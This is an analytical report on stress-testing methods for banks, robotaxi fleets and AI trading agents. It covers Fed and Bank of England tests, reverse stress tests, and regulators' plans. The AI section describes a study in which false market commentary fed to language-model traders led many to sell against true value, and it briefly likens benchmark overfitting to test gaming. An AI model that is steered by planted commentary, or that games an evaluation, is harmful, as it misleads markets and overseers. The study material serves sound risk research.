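The tester can't draw these variables separately, because one event can change several of them. A blackout may cut mobile capacity, close the depots and slow the tow crews within the same hour. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) describes tools for linking failures in this way and adding up the losses, although its example is a three-stage delivery business.

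The search also needs a different objective. In adaptive stress testing, every failure earns the same bonus, so a search of a robotaxi fleet would tend to return the most likely way for one car to stall. That is usually a small problem. Let ℓᵢ(x) be the loss that car i causes under conditions x, such as the number of minutes for which it blocks a lane, with extra weight near a fire station. The loss for the whole fleet is

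L(x) = Σ ℓᵢ(x)

The search should look for the conditions x with the highest probability p(x) among those where L(x) is at least K, a loss that the city could not easily absorb. The penalty for falling short of K becomes K − L(x), so a day with 300 blocked cars scores better than a day with three. A car that blocks a junction adds to the losses of the cars behind it, so the simulator has to run the cars together before adding up their losses.

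Perrier recommends expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases. Minimising the average of L(x) would not be enough, because the two fleets have the same average failure rate and would look equally good. Expected shortfall separates them because fleet B's failures all fall on the same few days. Once a search has found the dangerous conditions, importance sampling or subset simulation could estimate how often L(x) exceeds K.

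Generating camera images for 1,000 cars at once would take a lot of computing power, but most of the search can be done without them. A company could use detailed simulations of one car to measure how often it requests help at a dark signal, then use that rate in a simpler model of the city in which cars are points on a map. Cars in a jam may behave differently from a car on its own, so the company would have to rerun parts of the simple model's worst jams in detail.

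The tester can get some of the probabilities from outage records and from the company's own data on staffing and car positions. For events without a record, the tester could instead measure how far the conditions are from normal, as some designers of bank stress tests do, or just report the largest losses the search found.

The five variables in the table would still leave gaps. A simulator that gave every car a full battery could run a billion evenings without reproducing the empty batteries that worsened the jam in the Presidio.

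## How bank stress tests choose their disasters

A bank stress test estimates how much a bank would lose in a hypothetical crisis and whether it would have enough capital left to keep lending. Capital is, roughly, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses. American supervisors began publishing such tests in early 2009, during a financial crisis. Crises of that size are too rare for reliable statistics, so supervisors write a scenario and calculate its effects, and their main difficulty is deciding which scenario to write.

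### One recession for 32 banks

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, tests banks with at least $100 billion in assets. It tests the largest every year and most of the others every other year. It published its latest results in June (Federal Reserve, 2026). The scenario is a severe global recession with extra stress in property and corporate debt.

| Variable | 2025 scenario | 2026 scenario |
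|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | up 5.9 points to 10% | up 5.5 points to 10% |
| Economic output | down 7.8% | down 4.6% |
| House prices | down 33% | down 30% |
| Commercial property prices | down 30% | down 39% |
| Share prices | down 50% | down 58% |
| Interest rate on 3-month government debt | down 4.3 points to 0.1% | down 3.6 points to 0.1% |
| Interest rate on 10-year government debt | down 3.3 points to 1.0% | down 1.8 points to 2.3% |
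| Extra interest on medium-grade corporate bonds | up 3.9 points to 5.0% | up 4.7 points to 5.7% |

Each bank sends data on its loans and other assets to the Federal Reserve, which runs its own models on the data. The expected loss on a loan is usually modeled as the probability of default, times the share of the debt that the bank would not recover, times the amount owed at default. Suppose a customer owes $4,000 on a credit card and would borrow another $2,000 before defaulting. With a 20% chance of default and 90% of the debt unrecoverable, the expected loss is 0.2 × 0.9 × $6,000 = $1,080, or 27% of what the customer owes today. The scenario affects the first two numbers. Higher unemployment makes default more likely, and lower house prices reduce what a bank recovers on a mortgage.

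The 32 banks in the 2026 test would lose $708 billion over nine quarters. Credit cards account for $203 billion and loans to businesses for $158 billion. American mortgages account for only $23 billion, even with house prices down 30%. The banks would earn about $719 billion before those losses, so as a group they would roughly break even.

The main result is a capital ratio, which is a bank's highest-quality capital as a percentage of its assets, with riskier assets counting for more. The banks' combined ratio falls from 12.8% to a low of 11.2% and then recovers to 12.7%. Every bank stays above the legal minimum of 4.5%. First Citizens comes closest to it, at 6.7%. The brokerage company Charles Schwab, which makes few risky loans, ends the recession with a higher ratio than it started with.

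Normally the result sets each bank's stress capital buffer, which is capital it must hold on top of the minimum. The buffer equals the fall in the bank's ratio during the test plus a year of planned dividends, and can't be lower than 2.5%. First Citizens' ratio falls by 4.5 points, so the formula would give it a buffer of at least 4.5%. A bank that dips into its buffer faces limits on dividends and bonuses.

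The result had no such effect this year because the Federal Reserve decided in February to leave all buffers unchanged until 2027 while it revised its models. The banks still treated the result as good news. JPMorgan Chase raised its dividend and announced a $50 billion share buyback, according to ABC News' *All 32 of the nation's biggest banks clear the Fed's annual* (2026).

The fall of 1.6 points was smaller than in any annual test since 2020. The Federal Reserve attributes most of the improvement over 2025 to higher interest income, which added half a point, so a milder recession is not the main reason. Larger loan losses offset some of that gain. The comparison with 2025 is imperfect because only 22 banks took that year's test.

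### Why all the banks get the same scenario

Testing every bank against the same scenario makes it possible to add up their losses. The $203 billion of credit card losses is a meaningful total because all of it would occur in the same recession. If each bank chose its own scenario, one might test itself against a property crash and another against a fall in share prices, and both could pass while holding the same vulnerable loans.

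A common scenario also makes the banks' results comparable. American Express would lose 9.5% of its credit card balances and Capital One 21.8%. Since both face the same unemployment rate, the gap comes from differences in their customers and loans, as the Federal Reserve models them, not from one bank making more pessimistic assumptions.

City officials could use the same approach with robotaxis. Each company may plan to hire local tow trucks in a blackout, and each plan may be sound by itself. If every company had to report how many trucks it would need in the same blackout, officials could compare the total with the number of trucks in the city.

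However, the Federal Reserve mostly calculates each bank's losses separately. The scenario fixes the fall in property prices at 39%, so prices fall no further if many banks sell repossessed offices in the same month. The models also assume that a bank's assets stay roughly constant, whereas real banks might stop lending and deepen the recession. An opinion piece in American Banker warned that assessing exposures in isolation tends to understate how losses spread within a bank and across the system. Using a common scenario shows which banks the same shock would hit, but very little about how those banks would then affect each other.

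All the banks also depend on the judgment of one scenario writer and one set of models. Til Schuermann, an early architect of the American test, says in *US Fed urged to curb reliance on its own stress-test models* that the regime is unusual in putting "all of its stress-testing capital eggs" into the supervisor's models. He would use the banks' own projections as well. An error in the supervisor's model is also a shared cause of failure, since it can leave every bank with too little capital against the same event.

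### Measuring how plausible a scenario is

A stress scenario has to be severe, or every bank will pass, and it has to be plausible, or nobody will act on the result. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) explains that, to be plausible, the scenario should resemble American recessions since the Second World War. The scenario's designers first choose a path for unemployment and then make the other variables broadly consistent with it. They make unemployment rise to a high level however low it starts, so the test is harsher in good times, when banks tend to take more risks.

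This still leaves a lot to judgment. In *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios* (2009), Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues proposed to measure plausibility and then let a computer search for the worst case. Let x be the list of changes in the scenario, each measured from its expected value. Let Σ be the covariance matrix, which records how much each variable usually moves and how closely the variables move together. The distance of the scenario from normal conditions is d, where

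d² = xᵀΣ⁻¹x

For a single variable, d is just the number of standard deviations from the average. For two variables in standard deviations, x₁ and x₂, with correlation ρ, the formula becomes

d² = (x₁² + x₂² − 2ρx₁x₂) / (1 − ρ²)

Suppose share prices and house prices each fall by two standard deviations. If they are uncorrelated, d² is 8. If their correlation is 0.8, d² is only 4.4, because the two usually fall together, which makes a joint fall less surprising.

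| Correlation | Share prices | House prices | d² | Chance of a scenario at least this far from normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | down 2 | down 2 | 8 | 1.8% |
| 0.8 | down 2 | down 2 | 4.4 | 11% |
| 0.8 | down 2 | unchanged | 11.1 | 0.4% |
| 0.8 | down 2 | down 1.6 | 4 | 14% |
| 0.8 | down 2 | up 2 | 40 | 2 in a billion |

The last column assumes that the variables follow a normal distribution. When two variables usually move together, a crash in one that leaves the other untouched, as in the third row, is less plausible than a crash in both, even though changing only one may seem more cautious. Breuer and colleagues show that the most plausible way to complete a partial scenario is to set each remaining variable to its expected value, given the variables already chosen. Here, that means a fall of 1.6 standard deviations in house prices. A robotaxi tester who simulates a large blackout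 with a perfect mobile network makes the same mistake of changing one variable and leaving a related one alone.

The tester then sets a limit on d² and searches for the scenario within it that causes the largest loss. In this example, the limit is 8 and the correlation is 0.8. Bank A loses $1 billion for each standard deviation that share prices or house prices fall. Its worst scenario is a fall of about 2.7 standard deviations in both, which costs it $5.4 billion. Bank B loses $1 billion for each standard deviation that share prices fall but gains $1 billion for each that house prices fall. In its worst scenario, share prices fall 0.9 standard deviations and house prices rise by the same amount, which costs it $1.8 billion.

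In Bank A's worst scenario, Bank B would lose nothing, so a supervisor who tested both banks with it would conclude that Bank B was safe. Searching for each bank's worst scenario separately would find both weaknesses, but the supervisor couldn't add up the losses because they would come from different scenarios. A reasonable compromise is to test both banks on the scenario with the largest combined loss, then check each bank against its own worst case.

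The method depends on Σ, which analysts have to estimate from past data. Markets that move separately in ordinary years often fall together in a crisis, so an estimate from ordinary years can lead the test to exclude the joint fall that matters. With a limit of 6, for example, a tester who believed the correlation was 0 would reject a joint fall of two standard deviations, while one who knew it was 0.8 would include it. Large moves also happen more often in real markets than a normal distribution implies.

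For robotaxis, a tester could compute d² from records of outages, traffic and mobile data use. But like subset simulation, this method can't find a mistaken command that stops every car.

### Starting from the failure

In a reverse stress test, the tester decides what counts as failure and then looks for the most plausible scenario that would cause it. This means minimising d² among the scenarios with a loss of at least K. If Bank A fails when it loses $4 billion, the most plausible cause is a fall of two standard deviations in both prices, with a d² of 4.4. Under a normal distribution, the scenario with the lowest d² also has the highest probability density. Adaptive stress testing also looks for the most plausible failure scenario, but searches one time step at a time.

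British regulators introduced reverse stress testing after the 2008 crisis. Their rules require many banks and other financial firms to identify circumstances that would make their business plan unviable, assess how likely these are, and take precautions if the risk is unacceptably high. A firm can become unviable well before it runs out of capital, because customers and lenders may lose confidence and leave first. Most firms carry out reverse stress tests with discussion and judgment more than with equations.

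The approach makes it harder to choose a comfortable scenario, since a scenario that the firm survives doesn't count as an answer. But a firm can still avoid awkward conclusions by choosing an absurd scenario. For example, managers could complete the exercise without learning anything by reporting that only a nuclear war would ruin the firm. Requiring firms to find a range of circumstances helps a little, and searching for the lowest d² would help more.

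Waymo could have used a reverse stress test before the San Francisco blackout. The remote staff in the worked example could handle 350 cars. An engineer could have started from that limit and asked what might make more than 350 cars need help in the same hour. Anyone who knew the size of the fleet would soon think of a power cut, and perhaps a fireworks show.

### Feeding the firms' reactions back in

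In September 2022, British pension funds had to sell government bonds, called gilts, to raise cash. Their sales pushed prices down, which forced more sales, until the Bank of England bought £19.3 billion of gilts. A test of one fund at a time would have had to treat the price of gilts as given, although the funds' own sales were lowering it.

The Bank launched its system-wide exploratory scenario in June 2023 to study this kind of feedback. About 50 firms took part, including banks, insurers, pension funds, hedge funds and the clearing houses that stand between buyers and sellers. They all received the same scenario, a shock over ten business days in which interest rates rose sharply and share and bond prices fell. Each firm reported its losses, how much cash it would need, and what it would sell or borrow to get it.

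The Bank of England then combined the firms' answers, checked whether they were compatible, and ran a second round in which it told the firms how the others would behave. In an invented example, five pension funds each need £2 billion within a week and plan to borrow it from the same bank, which plans to lend £4 billion in total. Each plan looks sound on its own, but together they leave the funds £6 billion short. In the second round, the funds learn about the bank's limit and say what they would do instead. If they all say they would sell bonds, the Bank of England can estimate how far bond prices would fall and how much more cash the funds would then need.

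The actual exercise found a gap of this kind. Firms expected to borrow more against their gilts than the banks were willing to lend. The gilt market kept working in the scenario, partly because pension funds and others had built up larger cash reserves since 2022. But trading in sterling corporate bonds would have become very difficult, because many firms planned to sell them and few planned to buy.

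The Bank published its findings in November 2024 alongside a new approach to its ordinary bank tests, as its official Nathanaël Benjamin described in a 2025 speech. The exercise has since influenced policy. At a press conference recorded in Bank of England (2025), deputy governor Sarah Breeden said the exercise had shown that the resilience of borrowing against gilts "needed to improve". Many of these loans are very short and have no "haircut", so the borrower can get the full value of the bonds in cash and the lender has no cushion if their price falls. The Bank has asked firms to include this risk in their own stress tests.

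The exercise relied on firms to predict their own behaviour, and people in a real panic may not follow the plan they gave to a regulator. It also took nearly a year and a half to work through one scenario. But no firm could pass or fail, so firms had less reason to give flattering answers than in a test that sets their capital. Asking them was also probably the only practical way to learn what they intended to do. Researchers who study AI trading agents can instead run the agents many times.

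A regulator or insurer could use the same design to find out whether businesses that rely on hosted AI models would have a working backup, which the businesses can't find out alone. It could ask each business which model it would switch to if its main developer's models were unavailable for a week, then add up the requests that would go to each remaining developer. It could then ask those developers how many requests they could serve and whom they would serve first, and tell the businesses the result, which would show some of them that they had no backup.

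### Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the banks that failed in 2023

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are American companies that buy and guarantee mortgages. Before the 2008 crisis, their regulator used a stress test to decide how much capital they needed. Both still met that requirement in 2008, the year the government had to take them over. The Treasury eventually spent $187.5 billion on the rescue, though the companies later paid back more than that in dividends.

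In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015) traced a stress test's failure to both its loss model and its scenario. The regulator had estimated how often borrowers would default from the records of older mortgages and never updated the estimates. Lending changed a great deal during the housing boom, and new data would have produced considerably higher predicted default rates. The test also assumed a much smaller fall in house prices than the one that occurred. A better scenario would therefore have fixed only one of the two problems. A robotaxi company could make the same mistake as the regulator if it simulated blackouts using the rate at which an earlier version of its software had asked for help.

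The regulator had written the equations into a federal regulation, so they were public, but it could change them only by amending the regulation. Publication did not lead anyone to correct them in time, which weakens the case that disclosure keeps a test accurate.

The other failure concerns interest rates. The Federal Reserve models its scenarios on past recessions, in which rates typically fell, so its 2022 scenario kept short-term rates near zero and lowered long-term ones. That year the Fed actually raised its main rate by more than four percentage points to fight inflation. When rates rise, existing bonds that pay a lower rate lose value, and Silicon Valley Bank held many such bonds. In March 2023 it sold some at a loss of $1.8 billion, and its depositors withdrew $42 billion in one day. Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed within days of each other, and First Republic failed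 in May.

The Federal Reserve had not tested any of these banks. Silicon Valley Bank had grown past $100 billion so recently that its first test was due in 2024. Signature and First Republic were outside the Federal Reserve's programme because they had no holding company and a different agency supervised them. The choice of scenario still deserves some blame, because a test with rising rates would have shown supervisors how much the larger banks stood to lose and might have led them to look at the smaller ones.

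Silicon Valley Bank could have passed even a stress test with rising rates, because accounting rules let it leave the falling value of most of its bonds out of its capital ratio unless it sold them. The test also measures capital, but the bank collapsed because its depositors ran. To catch the problem, supervisors would have needed to include the bank in the test, choose a scenario with rising rates, count the unsold bonds at their market value and model a run.

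The American scenario still has interest rates falling. In the 2026 test, lower rates gave some banks gains on their bonds, which softened the recession for them. These gains were smaller than in 2025 because rates fell less. The 2025 British test examined how the country's seven largest banks and building societies would fare in a recession with higher global interest rates, according to FF News' *Bank of England launches the 2025 Bank Capital Stress Test*. Both choices are reasonable, since both kinds of recession have happened. But a bank that does well when rates fall may do badly when they rise, like Bank B in the earlier example, so a supervisor who runs only one of these scenarios will miss some weak banks. Running a second scenario takes little extra work once the models exist.

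### Whether to publish the test in advance

The Federal Reserve has decided to reveal much more about its stress test. On 30 September 2026, its board voted 6–1 to invite public comment each year on the scenarios and on important changes to the models, and to average each bank's results over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Banks with large trading operations will face two market shocks each year, and the one that causes the larger loss will count (鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*). Using two shocks makes the test slightly less reliant on a single scenario.

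Banks had been pressing for disclosure for years, and their trade groups sued the Federal Reserve in December 2024. SIFMA (2026), a letter from several of these groups, argues that public comment is critical for the Federal Reserve to comply with the law on how agencies make rules. The Federal Reserve adds the practical reason that a bank that understands the models can work out how much capital a new line of business will require. Outsiders may also find errors in published models, while a secret model could be as outdated as the one for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac without their knowing.

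The main argument against disclosure is that banks will adjust their business to suit the test. According to the National Law Review, the Federal Reserve worried years earlier that banks could move into whatever business did well under the models, and that large banks would then hold more similar assets. The campaign group Better Markets makes the same argument and also fears that banks would stop analysing risk themselves.

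Suppose ten banks each hold $50 billion of asset X and $50 billion of asset Y. In a real crisis both assets would lose 6%, but the published model predicts 3% for X and 9% for Y. So the banks sell Y to investors outside the test and buy X.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Holdings of X at each bank | $50 billion | $100 billion |
| Total loss according to the test | $60 billion | $30 billion |
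| Total loss in a crisis that hits both assets | $60 billion | $60 billion |
| Total loss if only X falls, by 20% | $100 billion | $200 billion |

The test result has improved by half, but the banks are no safer in a general crisis, and a crash in X would now do twice as much damage. This can happen without any bank cheating, because banks prefer assets that need less capital, and they all read the same model, so they choose the same assets. AI developers can likewise raise a model's score on a public benchmark by training it on similar questions, without improving it as much at the work the benchmark is supposed to measure.

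Supporters of disclosure reply that examiners can watch for such shifts. GARP (2026), an article from an association of risk managers, quotes a promise that supervisors will "closely monitor changes in firms' portfolios". That would help if one bank made an obvious change just before the test, but it would help less if all the banks changed their portfolios gradually, which might look like an ordinary market trend.

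The Federal Reserve asked for comments on the 2026 scenarios in October 2025, but the test used banks' balance sheets from the end of December, so banks had two months to adjust them. Using balance sheets from before the scenarios are published would remove that opportunity, and the Fed's proposal did include a change of date. But banks could still adjust to models that stay the same from year to year.

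Public comment can also slow improvements. The Federal Reserve left its 2026 models largely unchanged because they were out for comment. Public comment may also bring less scrutiny than its supporters hope. The Federal Reserve received only five comments on the draft scenarios, according to its *Review of Comments on Proposed 2026 Stress Test Scenarios*.

Starting in 2028, a bank's buffer will be based on a two-year average of its results. If results vary independently from year to year, averaging halves the typical change in the buffer, because each new result carries only half the weight. The Federal Reserve expects its reforms to reduce volatility by about 50%. But when a bank really has become riskier, only half of the increase will reach its buffer in the first year.

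Michael Barr, the only governor to vote against the reforms, warned that they would significantly weaken the tests and so make banks less resilient. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official at Better Markets, thinks the test has become too hollow to set capital requirements, and that supervisors should use it flexibly to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions.

Barr's warning seems justified for models and scenarios that banks can study before the snapshot. It is a weak argument against publishing them afterwards, or against publishing the results, which let outsiders check both the banks and the supervisor. *DFAST monoculture is its own test* criticizes the Federal Reserve for publishing fewer results than it used to (DFAST is the official name of the American test). Outsiders therefore can't easily see whether banks are copying the supervisor's models instead of building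 their own.

A city that tests robotaxi fleets could announce that next year's test will include a power cut, explain how it will score the result, and publish every company's score. It would wait until the day to choose the district, the hour and the number of absent staff. Companies could still prepare for power cuts in general, which is what the city wants. But if the city announced a power cut every year, they would have little reason to prepare for a flood.

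## Testing whether AI traders would sell at the same time

AI trading agents are programs, increasingly powered by large language models, that read prices and news and decide what to buy or sell. They are easier to test than the pension funds and hedge funds in the Bank of England's exercise because a researcher can give the same bad news to a hundred agents at once, record every order, and repeat the test with different news. Regulators mainly want to know whether the agents would herd, meaning all buy or all sell at the same time.

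### How selling leads to more selling

The feared crash starts when agents that run on the same model, or on models with similar training, interpret a damaging headline the same way and sell. Their sales lower the price, which leads many to sell again, either because the fall seems to confirm the news or because they have instructions to limit losses.

The size of the crash depends on that last step. Let k be the further percentage fall that the agents cause when they react to a fall of 1%. If the news itself lowers the price by 2%, the first reaction lowers it by another 2k, the next by 2k², and so on. The total fall, in percent, is

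2 + 2k + 2k² + … = 2/(1 − k)

as long as k is below 1. If k is 1 or more, the price keeps falling until somebody steps in to buy or the exchange stops trading.

In this invented example, k would be 1.2 if every agent sold in response to a fall. If some agents did nothing, k would be proportionally smaller.

| Share of agents that sell when the price falls | k | Total fall after 2% bad news |
|---|---|---|
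| 25% | 0.3 | 2.9% |
| 50% | 0.6 | 5% |
| 75% | 0.9 | 20% |
| 90% | 1.08 | No natural limit |

The fall grows by about 2 points when the share of agents rises from a quarter to half, and by another 15 when it rises to three quarters. As with the remote-assistance queue in San Francisco, a small trial would give little warning of the larger fall.

Faster selling leaves less time to intervene, though it doesn't change these totals. With k at 0.9, ten rounds of selling after the news bring the price down by 14%. Those rounds might take ten days if fund managers meet to discuss each sale, or ten minutes if agents decide alone.

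AI traders could all sell at the same time without anything breaking, unlike in the outages at Cloudflare and in Wuhan. An engineer checking the agents' logs afterwards would find nothing to repair, and a backup model might well have sold too. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the whole financial system, warned in November that agents could add to market stress even when working as intended, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

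### A simulated market of language models

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (September 2026), Ross, So and colleagues tested how language models behave as traders. They divided each order into two parts. The corrective part pushes the price towards the asset's fair value, so an agent that sees a price of $100 and a fair value of $120 buys in proportion to the $20 gap. The non-corrective part is everything the gap doesn't explain, such as a reaction to a recent trend or to analysts' opinions, and isn't necessarily a mistake.

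If the non-corrective parts are independent, they mostly cancel out across a large group. If they are correlated, they add up. For N agents whose non-corrective parts have variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the variance of the group's average is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as more agents join. The second doesn't, like the shared term in the beta-factor model.

To measure the correlation, Ross and colleagues gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios, which varied the gap, the price trend, the volatility and the analysts' views. A single model had a variance of 0.021, and the formula's second term came to 0.010, which implies an average correlation of nearly 0.5. The average of a thousand such models would therefore have about half the variance of a single model, compared with a thousandth if the models were independent.

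The correlation was stronger between models that scored higher on general tests of ability. Better models may share more hidden habits. Some of the correlation may also come from competence, because two strong models may both take the trend and the analysts into account while a weak one ignores them.

The simulated market has one asset and runs for 100 rounds. The asset's true value starts at $100, jumps to $120 in round 33 and drops to $90 in round 66. In each round the agents see the price, its recent history, their own cash and holdings, and an imprecise estimate of the true value. They trade alongside noise traders, which buy and sell at random, and a market maker, which quotes prices to both. After each round the price changes by

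δ × (purchases − sales)/N

where N is the number of traders and δ is larger in a thin market, where orders move the price more. The main measure is tracking error, the average distance between the price and the true value. The baseline is a market with only noise traders.

Ross and colleagues ran the market with one model at a time and gradually replaced the noise traders with agents. With accurate information, the tracking error fell steadily as the agents' share rose. The table gives the results for markets without noise traders.

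| Model | Strength of response to the gap | Tracking error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 1.51 | $1.33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.25 | $1.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.15 | $2.10 |

The agents' agreement helped here because they all bought when the price was too low. Sonnet has the highest general test scores of the three but left the largest pricing error because it traded most cautiously.

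In each round of the next experiment, every agent also received the same eight pieces of market commentary. In the neutral version, the pieces were generic and pointed in different directions. In the adversarial version, all eight said that the estimate of fair value was 25–30% too high and told the agents to trade on a lower figure. When the true value rose to $120, an agent that took 25% off got $90, so it sold at $100 an asset it should have bought.

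Every order pushed the price in the right direction when the commentary was neutral, but only 68% of Gemini's orders, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's did when it was adversarial. In markets without noise traders, the tracking error was five to seven times that of the noise-only baseline, in which everyone trades at random.

That multiple is larger than the false commentary alone would explain. If the agents had pushed the price 25–30% below the true value and then stopped, the tracking error would have been about $26 to $31. A price that stayed at $100 would have had an error of $10, and random trading would probably increase that error, so the ratio should be about three at most. Either the agents kept selling well below the valuation they had been given, which would look more like the feared spiral, or the baseline differed from the one the paper describes. The paper doesn't discuss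 the discrepancy.

The experiment shows that a shared false story can turn helpful agents into harmful ones. It is a poor guide to the size of the effect in a real market, where news is rarely unanimous for 100 rounds and doesn't usually tell traders which valuation to use. The baseline is also unfair to the agents in one respect, because noise traders can't read, so commentary can't mislead them. A regulator would want to know whether AI agents do worse than the people they replace, who can also panic over false news, but the experiment had no human traders.

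Ross and colleagues acknowledge that a market with a single asset and simplified trading leaves out much that could amplify or dampen the effect. For example, the agents they describe don't borrow, so a falling price never forces them to raise cash, as it forced the pension funds to do in 2022.

### Whether a mix of models would help

Ross and colleagues argue that having trading firms use models from different developers would not remove the main cause of the correlation. They found that the capability of two models predicted how similarly they behaved, but sharing a developer did not. Firms also have little incentive to choose different models, since each wants the most capable one even if a mixture would make the market safer.

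The evidence for this is weak. Seven models make 21 pairs, but each model appears in six of them, so the pairs are far from independent. The paper lists eight models for these experiments, two from each of four developers. Whichever model was left out, only three pairs can have shared a developer, which is too few to rule out an effect of sharing one. No simulated market contained more than one AI model, so the experiments did not test mixing models, the precaution that the paper calls into question.

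The theory in the paper's appendix is more favourable to a mixture. It divides the non-corrective variance into a part common to one family of models, a part from circumstances all agents share, and a part unique to each agent. If these parts were 30%, 20% and 50%, the correlation would be 0.5 between agents from the same family and 0.2 between agents from different families. Mixing many families would then remove more than half, but not all, of the risk that remains in a large group.

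The main circumstance the agents shared in the simulated market was their starting cash and holdings, so they reached their limits at about the same time. Real funds start with different portfolios, but they read much of the same news, and tests outside finance have found that models from different developers share errors. Using a mixture of models would probably make simultaneous selling less likely, but nobody knows by how much.

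### Parliament's request and the Bank's reply

In October 2025, Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets yet, but that herding was a possible one (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In January 2026, the Treasury Committee accused the Bank of a "wait-and-see" approach and said that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) "must conduct AI-specific stress testing" to prepare firms for market shocks driven by AI.

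Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor, rejected the criticism on 1 April in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. Breeden wrote that the Bank was already analysing scenarios for how AI investment and adoption might affect the economy and financial markets. It was also developing simulations with authorities abroad to find out when AI trading agents would herd and whether different objectives would make herding less likely.

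This did more to address the charge of passivity than to meet the request. The Treasury Committee wanted to improve firms' readiness, but neither project requires a trading firm to submit its agents or its plans. The scenario analysis also covers much broader risks, such as a collapse in the price of AI companies' shares.

The simulation work became public in June as Project Logos, a collaboration between the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. According to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), language models will manage portfolios in a simulated market, and researchers will compare their decisions with those of managers that follow fixed rules. These managers would be a better baseline than random traders, though fixed rules are still a crude substitute for people. The project is still under way.

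Later statements put more emphasis on stopping a crash. In a speech on 30 June, *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) asked whether markets need something like circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for an AI kill switch at the end of September (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*). By November, Hall had warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

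The Bank may yet run the kind of test the Treasury Committee requested. AI is one option for its next system-wide exploratory scenario, the exercise in which firms learn how the others reacted and then respond again. But the Bank had not decided by October, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg, as reported in Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026).

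### The resilience test planned for 2027

The Bank's November 2026 Financial Stability Report confirmed plans for a different test, a scenario about frontier AI (the most capable models) in the 2027 Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the test will examine how firms and the wider sector respond to AI-related cyber incidents and restore their services. A separate exercise in December 2026 is to test how the financial authorities coordinate when several such incidents happen at once.

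Firms seem to share the Bank's concern about cyberattacks. In research by the Bank and the FCA, 88% of responding firms expected frontier AI's cyber capabilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years.

The 2027 test covers breakdowns that affect several banks at once, such as an attack that stops their payments. It doesn't seem to cover trading agents that all react to an event in the same way. A bank could restore its payments within an hour and pass, even if its trading agent would sell at the same moment as everyone else's.

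### How much freedom firms give their agents

The best recent figures on AI use come from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the fourth AI survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, published in October. Business Quarter gives these results for firms that completed the full survey.

| What the firm's AI agents may do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people control | 80% |
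| Act within defined restrictions | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy | 22% |
| Act with broad autonomy | 2% |

The percentages count firms, not trades or money, so a firm whose agent sorts invoices counts as much as one whose agent trades bonds. The 2% could be a few small companies or one that handles a large share of a market. Breeden said in the June speech that firms mostly used autonomous AI in trading for lower-risk tasks such as research. In November, the Financial Policy Committee still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions to be limited. On this evidence, the Bank is probably right that AI agents don't yet control enough trading to cause a crash by themselves.

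That could change quickly. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) warned that the risks were likely to increase, "potentially rapidly", as firms expanded their use of advanced AI. The first system-wide exercise took nearly a year and a half, and the current one, on private markets, will not finish until 2027. If the Bank waits to start an exercise on AI agents until they do a large share of the trading, the results may come too late.

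Human control offers less protection than the survey might suggest. If most firms take advice from similar models and their managers usually accept it, those firms may still all sell on the same day, though not in the same minute.

The Bank could act now by asking each trading firm which models it uses, what those models are allowed to do and how much money they influence. This would take far less time than a full exercise, and it would show how close the market is to the point at which herding matters. It would also supply the mix of models needed for a realistic simulation.

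### What a useful test would vary

| Variable | Conditions to compare | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Model mix | One model, several from one developer, several from many developers | How much does variety reduce joint selling? |
| Shared news | Accurate, mixed or false, and sent to all agents or only some | Do the agents make the same mistake together? |
| Speed | One decision per second, minute or day | Would people have time to intervene? |
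| Trading halts | No halt, a short halt for everyone, a switch that stops only AI agents | Does the selling resume afterwards? |

The agents should also start with different holdings and debts, so that they don't reach their limits together just because the tester gave them identical portfolios.

The most direct test would measure k. A tester could lower the price by 1% without any news and see how the agents respond. If they buy, k is negative and they steady the market. If they sell, the tester can calculate how much further their sales would push the price down. The tester should then repeat the trial with a larger share of agents and after bad news, because agents that buy on a quiet day may sell in a crisis.

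Measuring k also gives an earlier warning than measuring the size of the crash. In the example at the start of this section, doubling the share of agents that sell from 25% to 50% raises the total fall only from 2.9% to 5%, which might not alarm anyone. But k doubles from 0.3 to 0.6, and at that rate a tester would expect it to reach 1 when about 83% of the agents sell.

Traders can all sell at once for good reason. If a company admits to fraud, its shares should fall, and any sensible trader would sell. Herding is dangerous if the price falls well below what the news justifies, keeps falling after a correction, and falls further than it would with human or rule-based traders who received the same news. If k were close to 1 at a share of agents that the market could soon reach, there would be a strong reason to act before the market reached that share.

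Trading halts need testing because they could backfire. If the price that triggers a halt is known in advance, AI agents might rush to sell before the market reaches it. If the agents all still try to sell when trading resumes, the halt only delays the fall. A switch that stops AI agents also stops any that were buying, which could make the fall worse if AI agents had become the market's main buyers.

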